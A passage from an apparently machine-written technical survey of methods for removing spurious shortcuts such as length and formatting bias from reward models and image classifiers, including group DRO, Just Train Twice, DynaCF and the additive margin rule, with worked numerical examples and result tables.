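In the fraction, 600 and 100 are the numbers of aligned pairs with formatting right and wrong, and the two 150s are the corresponding numbers of conflicting pairs. Changing either group's weight multiplies one number in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same factor, so the fraction stays the same and only the length weight changes. With equal group weights, the length weight is −0.357, the same overcorrection that a frozen length helper causes. The group losses are then 0.571 and 0.584, so group DRO ends up very close to equal weights.

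Bu and colleagues' length-balanced reward model overcorrected too, although their experiment can't show which correlated feature was responsible, if any was.

Correlation between cues can also hurt an invariance method. Suppose that longer answers tend to contain more substance, so that content points to the chosen response in 75% of the aligned pairs. If the overall rate is still 65%, the rate in the conflicting pairs is only about 42%. Content then looks unstable across the groups, as formatting does, and the penalty suppresses both. Whether the correlation helps therefore depends on which cue is correlated with length, and the groups don't show which one it is.

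### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, raised a more basic objection to inferring groups from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two features that each take two values. Feature 1 agrees with the label in 75% of examples and feature 2 in 85%, and the two are independent given the label. Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which such data could arise:

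- Feature 1 is the valuable one, with a stable 75% agreement. Feature 2 is spurious: it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, and the average is 85%.
- Feature 2 is the valuable one, with a stable 85% agreement. Feature 1 is spurious: it agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another, and the average is 75%.

Once the examples from the two environments are mixed, both processes produce the same distribution. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels must treat the two cases alike, so it will pick the wrong feature in at least one of them, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of this kind, there is another process that produces the same data but has different valuable features.

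The coloured digits already match the first case, with shape as feature 1 and colour as feature 2. For the second case, they built a new dataset, MCOLOR, in which the images look the same but colour is the valuable feature and the digit's shape is the shortcut. In both cases, the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the test data. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Coloured digits (shape valuable) | MCOLOR (colour valuable) |
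|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, valuable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary, full input | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL, inferred groups | 67.2% | 17.8% |

On MCOLOR, EIIL did far worse than ordinary training. Its reference model learned colour, as it had on the original digits, and EIIL then trained a model to ignore colour. EIIL had worked on the original digits because the feature that is easier to learn from the pooled data happened to be the wrong one. IRM did well on both datasets because the true environments show which feature's reliability changes.

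The same problem affects preference data. In the running example, three cues are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time, and we chose to call the 65% cue "content" when we built the example. The 1,000 pairs would be identical if people wanted well-formatted answers and the 65% cue were a distraction.

### What extra information has to provide

Lin and colleagues address this with auxiliary information, meaning facts recorded with each example, such as when or where it was collected. Their method, ZIN, uses only that information to learn how to divide the data into environments. They show that ZIN finds the valuable features if the auxiliary information meets two conditions. First, once the valuable features are known, no split based on the information may help predict the label further. Second, for every spurious feature, at least one such split must make the feature's relation to the label vary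 between environments. Under their other assumptions, both conditions are also necessary.

EIIL breaks the first condition because it can assign each training example to a group separately. The search can therefore group examples by the label itself, which makes even a valuable feature look unstable. Splitting pairs into aligned and conflicting groups doesn't necessarily cause this problem, but only the choice of reference model prevents the search from choosing splits that do.

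Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA, where the task was to recognise a smile and the shortcut was gender. Instead of gender, they gave ZIN other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training and 50.5% with EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one annotation, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with the true gender groups. So auxiliary information can suffice, but a single annotation gave no benefit here.

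For preference pairs, the annotator's identity might serve this purpose. It would meet the second condition for length if some annotators favour long answers much more than others, but not if all favour them equally, because of the limit that Ferrara and colleagues proved. It would fail the first condition if annotators also disagree about what makes an answer good, which seems likely for open questions.

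Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, accept the impossibility result but do not use auxiliary information. They work with graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and assume that either the valuable part or the spurious part of a graph always has the stronger link to the label. Their method trains an assistant model that is prone to the shortcut, then separates the graphs this model predicts correctly from those it gets wrong. This resembles using a bias-only model on preference pairs, but it relies on an assumption about cue strength instead of outside data. Chen and colleagues also state that a spurious feature's relation to the label must vary between environments. Otherwise, no algorithm can distinguish it from a valuable feature, even when the environments are known. Formatting does not meet this condition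 in the independent version of the running example.

### How many shortcuts two groups can expose

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, quantify that condition for a simplified linear setting with normally distributed features. Environments in their model differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If those shifts are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the valuable features. If the shifts vary in enough directions, the amount of data needed falls as the differences between environments grow.

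Zhou and colleagues' main sufficient condition requires the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction. Two environments provide only one difference, so they can expose at most one spurious direction. In general, the condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, though Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice if the spurious features have further structure.

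Reward models don't meet the assumptions of this theorem, but counting directions explains the running example well. With independent shortcuts, the groups of 700 and 300 pairs differ only in length, so length is the only direction they expose. With correlated shortcuts, they expose a mixture of length and formatting. A model could still combine length and formatting so that the differences between the groups cancel, and keep some of the bias. By this count, two shortcuts require at least three groups, and bias labels for both would supply four.

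Zhou and colleagues also tested image benchmarks under low and high diversity. With high diversity, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 79% to 87% on Waterbirds and from 85% to 91% on CelebA. The high-diversity versions also had a much weaker shortcut, so diversity may not explain all of these gains. On Waterbirds, ordinary training, which doesn't use groups, improved even more, from 68% to 84%. The coloured-digit experiment tests diversity more directly because it varied how much colour's reliability differed between the training environments. IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with no difference to 84% with a large one, although ordinary training also rose, from 54% to 76%.

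The data cannot show whether length is the shortcut, so a developer who restricts the reference model's input to length is assuming that it is before any training. Creager and colleagues made the same kind of assumption about colour when they hand-coded their reference model. If people do value longer answers, the main reward model will unlearn something useful, as happened with colour in MCOLOR. The developer has made no such assumption about formatting, so the procedure treats it the same way as content.

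## Example weights from a weak model's mistakes

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and give more weight to the examples that a biased model gets wrong. Product-of-experts training does this implicitly. Two studies of classifiers, from 2020 and 2021, used explicit weights. In both, the biased model receives the whole input, so the developer doesn't have to specify the shortcut.

### Learning from Failure

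Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first tested which shortcuts do harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images where the two were unrelated, compared with 96.41% after training on images without the link. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although the digit predicted the colour just as reliably as the colour predicted the digit. The paper concludes that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real task. When the network was learning to name the digit, its loss on images where colour and digit matched quickly fell to near zero, while its loss on the other images rose at first and fell only later.

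Their method trains two networks side by side. The first becomes biased through its loss, generalized cross-entropy:

biased loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. For larger q, each example's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q. When q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network learns little from examples whose labels contradict its predictions.

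The second network, the one to keep, trains on the ordinary loss with a weight for each example:

weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

Both losses in this formula are ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the main network gives the correct label a probability of 60%. The weight is 0.09 if the biased network gives that label 95%, and 0.85 if it gives 5%. An example that both networks get equally wrong has a weight of 0.5, which gives some protection against wrong labels. This protection ends once the main network memorises the wrong label, because its loss then falls and the weight rises towards 1.

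The table gives accuracy on test data in which the shortcut is uninformative. In the corrupted photographs, each kind of object usually comes with one kind of image damage. The celebrity faces come from CelebA, again with gender as the shortcut. Of the three methods, only Group DRO used labels for the shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary | *Learning from Failure* | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 95% aligned | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
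| Coloured digits, 99.5% aligned | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted photographs, 95% aligned | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted photographs, 99.5% aligned | 17.93% | 31.66% | 29.26% |
| Celebrity faces, hair colour | 70.25% | 84.24% | 85.43% |
| Celebrity faces, heavy makeup | 62.00% | 66.20% | 64.88% |

The comparison with group DRO is a little unfair, because group DRO optimizes for the worst group, while the table shows an average. On the conflicting faces alone, group DRO did better on both tasks.

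The special loss was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the digits with 99% alignment fell from 74.01% to 49.90%, no better than without debiasing. The network trained with cross-entropy had learned some shape as well as colour, and it got about half of the conflicting images right. The deliberately biased network did little better than guess on those images, so its mistakes identified them much more reliably.

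### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, dropped both the special loss and the side-by-side training. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated λ times.

The second model therefore minimises

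loss = λ × (sum of losses in the error set) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

Without early stopping, a large network could fit almost every example and leave the error set empty.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, image and text datasets also used to test group DRO and EIIL. Averaged over the four, worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, and average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO with true groups. It also did better than *Learning from Failure*, whose alternating updates they think cause instability.

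Neither method uses group labels for the training examples, but a developer still has to choose the settings, which for *Just Train Twice* include the stopping point, λ, the learning rate and the regularisation strength. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels, and found such labels essential for their method and related ones. A developer can generate these labels with a script when the shortcut is length, but can't label examples for a shortcut that nobody suspects, and so can't tune the settings this way.

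Later work improved the results but still needed group labels for validation. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains a network's feature extractor on one part of the data and its final classification layer on another. Nguyen reports better results than *Just Train Twice* when group labels are available only for validation, and the method has only one setting to tune.

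### Two error sets in the running example

Both methods assume that the examples the first model gets wrong are mostly conflicting ones. In the running example, whether this holds depends on which cues the first model uses.

A length-only model misranks 300 pairs. The chosen response has the better content in 195 of them (65%), the same share as in the whole dataset. A model that uses all three cues misranks 215 pairs. The chosen response has the better content in about 49 of them (23%) and the worse content in the other 166.

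The next table shows what a linear main reward model learns when each misranked pair counts several times. The misranked pairs have the same total weight as the rest when each counts 2.33 times in the first error set and 3.65 times in the second.

| Error set | Copies of each misranked pair | Content weight | Length weight | Formatting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1 | 0.619 | 0.847 | 1.099 |
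| Length-only model, 300 pairs | 2.33 | 0.619 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Length-only model, 300 pairs | 10 | 0.619 | −1.455 | 1.099 |
| Three-cue model, 215 pairs | 3.65 | −0.043 | 0.203 | 0.452 |
| Three-cue model, 215 pairs | 10 | −0.540 | −0.317 | −0.096 |

As with group DRO, upweighting the length-only model's mistakes changes only the length weight, so if λ is too high, the main model favors short responses. Upweighting the three-cue model's mistakes lowers all three weights, and the content weight falls below zero first because content was the weakest cue. Most of the extra copies train the main model to give better content a lower score.

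A main model that can treat each combination of cues separately does even worse. With 3.65 copies, it follows length and formatting when they agree, and ranks the response with the *worse* content first whenever they disagree.

Stopping the first model early wouldn't help here. After a single gradient step, any two of its weights already outweigh the third, so it misranks the same 215 pairs as the fully trained model. Generalized cross-entropy wouldn't help either. At its optimum, it multiplies all three weights by 1 / (1 − q), which makes the model more confident but doesn't change any rankings.

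A nonlinear network may learn one cue well before the others, as happened with coloured digits. But colour matched the label in at least 95% of those training images and was much easier to learn than shape. Length and formatting are far weaker cues in preference data, and it isn't obvious that they are enough easier to learn than content for a language model's early mistakes to isolate them. The assumption that the easily learned cue is the bias also fails on MCOLOR, where that cue was the valuable one.

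### Hard, mislabelled and conflicting pairs

A first model that reads the text can misrank a pair because the shortcut points the wrong way, because the annotator made a mistake, or because the difference in quality is too subtle for it to detect. These cases look the same in a set of the model's errors. For debiasing, only the pairs where the shortcut points the wrong way clearly deserve more weight. Mislabelled pairs deserve less, and hard pairs may be worth extra attention but aren't especially informative about the shortcut.

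A more accurate first model makes it harder to tell conflicting pairs from mislabelled ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of labels are flipped at random. If the first model ranks 65% of pairs correctly by the true preference, it disagrees with the label on 31.5% of pairs because the model is wrong and on 6.5% because the label is wrong. Mislabelled pairs therefore make up 17% of its error set. That share rises to 50% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 68% for one that is right 95% of the time, so training the first model more thoroughly makes its mistakes less useful. A length-only model avoids the problem because it cannot learn enough to find the annotators' errors. If annotators are equally careless with long and short answers, wrong labels are as common in its error set as in the data overall.

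Timing doesn't separate conflicting examples from mislabelled ones either, because the loss on both typically drops late in training. Nam and colleagues compare their loss curves with an earlier finding that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, and they take this as support for the idea that networks learn easy patterns first.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared their method, which uses a fixed error set, with one that gives extra weight in every batch to the examples with the highest current loss. The fixed set led to much higher worst-group accuracy. One plausible reason is that once the main model has learned the conflicting examples, those with the highest loss are increasingly mislabeled ones, though they didn't test this.

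The problem is probably more serious for preference pairs than for bird photos. The ordinary reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT disagreed with the annotators on 38.5% of test pairs. Some of those disagreements must come from length bias, but on many of those pairs a second annotator might well have disagreed with the first.

### A weight from a bias score

Three weighting schemes from 2026 apply to reward models without training a separate biased model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May) uses a language model's judgment of bias. DynaCF (June) measures how the reward changes when surface features change. Wang and colleagues (September) derive weights from losses on a benchmark. The table compares these schemes with the two older methods.

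| Method | Separate biased model? | Must someone name the bias in advance? | Bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Failure* | Yes, trained alongside | No, but it must be easy to learn | For validation |
| *Just Train Twice* | Yes, an ordinary model stopped early | No, but it must be easy to learn | For validation |
| Rationality weight | No, a language-model judge | Yes, by type, when the judge needs calibration | 20 examples per type for calibration |
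| DynaCF | No, the reward model itself | Yes, through rewriting rules | None for training |
| Susceptibility weights | No, a benchmark | Indirectly, through the choice of benchmark | Built into the benchmark |

Horter and colleagues change a parameter that the Bradley–Terry model usually leaves at 1. This "rationality" β multiplies the score gap:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

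A low β means that the choice says little about which response is really better. They set it separately for each pair:

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets the value of D around which β drops, and k sets how sharply it drops. Because D describes the choice rather than the question, a pair keeps a high β when the question makes a mistake likely but the annotator avoids it.

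Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases, such as anchoring on the first number one hears. They labelled pairs of answers using simulated annotators, who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train a policy from Mistral 7B.

With any fixed β, the policy answered about 1.7% of test questions correctly. With β set for each pair, it answered 67.6% correctly, up from 42.4% before training. Accuracy was still 53.5% when the simulated annotators chose the biased answer five times as often as the correct one.

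A short calculation explains the size of the difference. If a question has three votes for the biased answer and one for the correct answer, the reward model scores the correct answer higher only if the β of its single vote is more than three times the β of each biased vote. A fixed β can't satisfy this because the ratio is always 1. If a judge gives scores of 0.8 for the biased choice and 0.2 for the correct one, setting θ = 0.5 and k = 10 makes the ratio about 20. With k = 2 the ratio would be only 1.8, and the biased answer would still win. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by accuracy on validation data, which had known correct answers in this experiment.

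The judge matters even more than these settings. On CogBias, the judge was Mistral 7B Instruct, which identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs after calibration. For each bias type, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores were systematically backwards, and reversed them if so. On the 21 types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the policy improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the policy improved by at most one point.

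They also added noise to the bias scores until the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. The average β difference was still larger on pairs the judge got right than on pairs it got wrong, though the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. That is encouraging, but they only recomputed β and did not train new models with the noisy scores.

Horter and colleagues tested only language-model judges, but a bias-only model could take the judge's place because the formula needs only a number between 0 and 1. In the running example, a length-only model would give D = 0.7 when the chosen response is longer and 0.3 when it is shorter. With θ = 0.5 and k = 4.24, pairs with a shorter chosen response would count 2.33 times as much as pairs with a longer one. If these values were used as plain example weights, they would bring the length weight to zero.

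### A weight from surface rewrites

DynaCF, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, uses the reward model in training as its own detector. Fixed rules rewrite the chosen response in up to six ways, for example by removing Markdown, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. For maths and code, the rules leave numbers and logic alone. The reward model then scores the rewrites, and the method compares each new gap with the original one:

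sensitivity = average change in the gap + μ × share of rewrites with a negative gap

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If the chosen response leads by 1.2 points and two rewrites reduce the lead to 0.9 and 0.6, the average change is 0.45 and the weight is 0.55. Liu, Miao and colleagues use the rewrites only to set the weight. Results got worse when they also trained on the rewrites as additional preference pairs.

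On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on Easy pairs changed by no more than 0.2 points. Training required about 12% more computation. This is a better trade-off than most length corrections offer, although Qwen3-4B still reaches only chance level on Hard pairs.

The design avoids part of the confusion in an error set, because no weight can exceed 1 and so a mislabelled pair gets no extra weight. But the second term of the sensitivity, as published, counts every rewrite with a negative gap, including rewrites of pairs that the model already ranked wrongly. It therefore reduces the weight of many conflicting pairs, whereas *Just Train Twice* would increase it. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If all gaps double during training, the sensitivities double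 too, even though the model's relative reliance on style hasn't changed.

The timing of the weight calculation made a large difference. When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the weights once, accuracy on Hard pairs was 38.5% if they did so before training and 40.2% if they did so after the first 5% of training, both below ordinary training. More frequent updates raised accuracy steadily, up to 50.0% for the full method. They explain that a reward model has not yet formed its shortcuts at the start of training, so early measurements mark the wrong pairs. *Just Train Twice* also fixes its weights after a short first training run, which may be too early for a reward model.

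### A weight from benchmark losses

Wang and colleagues compute their weights once, but from a fully trained reward model. They start from their Gemma 2 9B model and make small random changes to its parameters while keeping the training loss low. They record each variant's loss on each of 74,508 training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If a pair's loss and the Hard loss tend to rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. This estimated effect is the pair's susceptibility.

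The developer then states a target, such as a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Normal and Hard pairs. A matrix calculation uses the susceptibilities to find the smallest overall change in weights that should reach the target, and the developer trains a new reward model on the reweighted data. The weight came out negative for 5.3% of pairs, so Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs and used the weight's absolute value. A swapped pair can push the model much harder than a negative weight would. If the model scores the original chosen response two points above the rejected one, the swapped pair pushes 7.4 times as hard.

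| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Susceptibilities, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Susceptibilities, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Length difference only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The first three rows are averages over five runs. With three targets, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell by almost as much. The gain was 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to test the result, so the rise on Hard pairs is partly by design. RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, is a better check, though they consulted it when choosing the targets.

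The last row comes from a single run with weights that depend only on length difference, scaled to match the spread of the susceptibility weights. This run reversed the bias, much as too many copies did in the running example, and scored 9.4 points lower on RewardBench 2 than the equal-weight run it was paired with. Wang and colleagues did not tune the strength of the weighting and say a milder version might do better. The correlation between their own weights and length difference was only −0.23, so most of the variation in those weights came from something else.

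As a side effect, the three-target weights lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the Easy version of RM-Bench pairs whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response to these prompts is to help. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had swapped labels. The longer response was better because it answered a reasonable question, but the weighting method treated many of these pairs as examples of length bias.

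Setting the weights of those 2,112 pairs back to 1 shrank the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept all of the gain on Hard pairs. With fifteen targets, one for each combination of subject and difficulty, the fall was only 1.7 points, but the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 4.3.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The resulting weights can be reused for other models, at least within the same family. With the three-target weights from the 9B model, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

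## Removing one shortcut out of several

In the running example, every method that brought the length weight to zero left the main reward model ranking pairs by formatting. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar problem in image classification. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, they reported that training a classifier to rely less on one shortcut often made it do worse on images where a different shortcut misled it.

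### Cars, backgrounds and objects

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars, with two shortcuts of known strength. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to label the car as urban (a sedan, for example) or country (a truck, for example). In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, so most urban cars appear in settings like alleys and most country cars in settings like forest roads. The second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, also matches 95% of the time. The two shortcuts are independent given the label, as in the running example, so both match in 90.25% of training images and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test images, neither shortcut helps predict the label.

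Three of the methods Li and colleagues tested, *Learning from Failure*, *Just Train Twice* and EIIL, use a biased model instead of shortcut labels. For the last two, they tried training the biased model for one epoch (one pass through the data) and for two. The table restates their results as accuracy.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
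| Ordinary | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 85.6% | 78.8% | 34.0% |
| *Just Train Twice*, one epoch | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| *Just Train Twice*, two epochs | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| EIIL, one epoch | 91.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% |
| EIIL, two epochs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 45.9% |

Each debiased model does better than ordinary training in two columns and worse in the third. Training the reference model for one more epoch changes which shortcut gets worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the network learns the shortcuts. After one epoch, the reference model's predictions match the background's type in 82.6% of validation images and the object's type in 60.6%, so its mistakes mainly identify images with a misleading background. After two epochs, both figures are about 71%. This explains why the background is harder to isolate by then, but not why accuracy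 on images with misleading backgrounds fell below that of ordinary training.

Correct labels don't solve the problem if they cover only one shortcut. With background labels alone, group DRO reached 91.8% where only the background misled. Where only the object misled, it reached 69.1%, compared with 86.5% for ordinary training. With labels for both shortcuts, it reached 80.7%, 88.0% and 75.2% in the three columns.

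Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. The gain was 36 points after training that weakened the texture shortcut. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference amounts to three pictures, and UrbanCars is much better evidence.

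### The additive margin rule

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple model to work out when the effect occurs. Each input has one content cue and several shortcut cues. Each cue points to the correct label with a fixed probability, and the cues are independent given the label. The classifier adds up the weighted cues, like the linear reward model in the running example.

Alavi removes a shortcut by editing the training data, for instance by giving each picture a random background and keeping its label. The shortcut is then right only half the time. The strength s of a cue, which Alavi calls its salience, is the log-odds of the rate at which the cue is right. These strengths are also the weights that minimise the logistic loss, as in the running example, where they are 0.619 for content, 0.847 for length and 1.099 for formatting. A randomised shortcut has a strength of log(0.5/0.5)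 = 0, and the other weights stay the same.

Now take a group of examples in which content points the right way. The classifier's score in favour of the correct label is

margin = s(content) + sum of s over remaining shortcuts that help − sum of s over remaining shortcuts that mislead

The classifier is right if the margin is positive. Alavi proves the same rule for noise-free data, where long training moves a linear classifier towards the largest-margin solution. In that case, s is the square of a feature's magnitude, so a large, conspicuous shortcut counts for more even if every cue is perfectly reliable.

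The margin is lowest for examples where every remaining shortcut misleads. For these examples, it equals s(content) minus the strengths of all remaining shortcuts. Removing a shortcut means its strength is no longer subtracted, so the lowest margin always rises and worst-group accuracy never falls.

Other groups have no such protection. If a shortcut happens to help in some group, removing it lowers that group's margin by s. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when

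0 < margin before removal ≤ s(removed shortcut)

In the logistic version, the weight on the remaining shortcut hasn't changed, so the model relies on it no more than before. The model does worse on the group because the removed shortcut had been helping to offset the misleading one. A gap can therefore widen without any increase in reliance on the remaining shortcut, although Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps on UrbanCars as "amplified" reliance on it.

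The rule can also be tested on their data. Once the background has no influence, accuracy should be the same whether the object misleads alone or together with the background. One of their methods drops images until the labelled shortcut is uninformative. With background labels, it scored 56.2% and 56.8% on those two groups, whereas ordinary training scored 86.5% and 29.3%. With object labels, the groups to compare are the two with a misleading background, where the method scored 32.9% and 30.7%. Its scores are low partly because it keeps only about a tenth of the images, but they are nearly equal within each pair, as the rule predicts.

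Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theoretical model and draft the proofs. The logistic result is short enough to check by hand and agrees with the weights worked out in earlier sections.

### Length removed, formatting left

In the running example, the chosen response has the better content in 650 of the 1,000 pairs. The table applies the margin rule to them.

| Pairs with better content in the chosen response | Number | Nothing removed | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
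|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts help | 341 | 2.56 | 1.72 | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| Only formatting misleads | 114 | 0.37 | −0.48 | 1.47 | 0.62 |
| Only length misleads | 146 | 0.87 | 1.72 | −0.23 | 0.62 |
| Both mislead | 49 | −1.33 | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on these pairs | 650 | 92.5% | 75% | 70% | 100% |

The second row is the one that breaks. When content and length are on the right side and formatting is on the wrong one, the margin is

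0.619 + 0.847 − 1.099 = 0.367

Without length it becomes

0.619 − 1.099 = −0.480

Before removal, the margin on these 114 pairs was 0.367, which is smaller than the strength of the length shortcut (0.847), so removing that shortcut makes the margin negative. The model now gets these pairs wrong, and its accuracy on pairs with good content falls from 92.5% to 75%. The worst group's margin improves from −1.327 to −0.480 but is still negative, so accuracy on that group stays at zero.

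Overall accuracy falls by less, from 78.5% to 75%, because removing length also brings the model into agreement with the annotator on 79 pairs. In those pairs, the annotator chose the response with the *worse* content, which was also shorter but had more formatting. Content and length together outweighed formatting, but content alone does not. In the 114 pairs where the model stopped agreeing with the annotator, the annotator had chosen the better content.

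Removing formatting first would not help either, because accuracy on the 650 pairs would fall to 70%. Every group with good content has a positive margin only when both shortcuts are gone. A developer who removes one shortcut at a time and keeps each change only if the results improve would stop at the first step, whichever shortcut they removed first.

### When one removal is enough

By the same rule, all groups with good content come out right when content outweighs the remaining shortcuts together:

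s(content) > sum of s over all remaining shortcuts

The content cue's odds must exceed the product of the remaining shortcuts' odds. With length removed from the running example, content has odds of 1.86 to 1 and formatting has odds of 3 to 1, so the condition fails. Changing a single rate can make it hold. For each of three sets of rates, the table gives the lowest margin in any group with good content.

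| Content, length, formatting | Nothing removed | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 70%, 75% (running example) | −1.33 | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.62 |
| 80%, 70%, 75% (clearer content) | −0.56 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
| 65%, 70%, 60% (weaker formatting) | −0.63 | 0.21 | −0.23 | 0.62 |

Removing length is enough when content is clearer. The main reward model still has its full formatting bias, with a weight of 1.099, but content outweighs it and decides every pair. Accuracy is then 80% in all four shortcut groups, whereas the ordinary model scored zero in the group where both shortcuts mislead. With length and formatting at 70% and 75%, removing length is enough for any content rate above 75%. Above 87.5%, content outweighs both shortcuts combined, so it decides every pair even in the ordinary model.

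When formatting is a weaker shortcut than length, you have to remove length, and doing so is enough. The smallest set of shortcuts that is enough to remove always consists of the strongest ones, so Alavi proposes removing them in order of strength, measured by how far an edit moves the model's score. People often remove length first because it is easy to count, but that doesn't mean it is the strongest.

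One of Alavi's worked cases shows that results can be misleading when only some of the shortcuts have been removed. Content is right 80% of the time, and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. After the strongest shortcut is removed, the model becomes wrong on the group where only the 88% shortcut misleads, and worst-group accuracy stays at zero. Removing the 88% shortcut as well makes the model right on every group, even with the 60% shortcut still in place.

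Partial removal also leaves little room for bad edits. An edit meant to change a shortcut may damage the content while the old label stays in place, which makes content look less reliable. If this happens in a share δ of the edited examples, all groups stay right only while

δ < (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where p is the content rate and R is the sum of the remaining strengths. In the version with clearer content, removing length alone leaves a tolerance of 0.05/0.6 = 8.3%, and removing both shortcuts raises it to 50%.

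### Simulations and small images

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data that match the assumptions. The rule's predictions differed from the results of logistic regression on 100,000 examples in 0.39% of 7,680 cases, all close to a tie. In a further 200 random settings with three shortcuts, Alavi removed each shortcut in turn from every possible starting point and recorded the effect on each group. The rule predicted that 813 groups would get worse, and 98.4% of them did. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, 35% of them got worse, because the shortcut kept part of its weight and still helped.

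In a harder test, Alavi trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Alavi added four shortcuts: a black or white patch in the corner, a faint red or blue tint, a coloured border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each matched the label 95% of the time. For each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts to remove, Alavi trained five networks from scratch and tested them on all 16 combinations of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

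With no shortcuts removed, the networks scored 99.2% on ordinary test data and 0% in the worst group. Removing all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone, and accuracy on ordinary data fell to about the same level. When only the tint was left in, worst-group accuracy was just 20 to 27%, depending on the training settings. This fits the rule, since a content cue at 73% has a strength of about 1 and a shortcut at 95% has a strength of 2.9.

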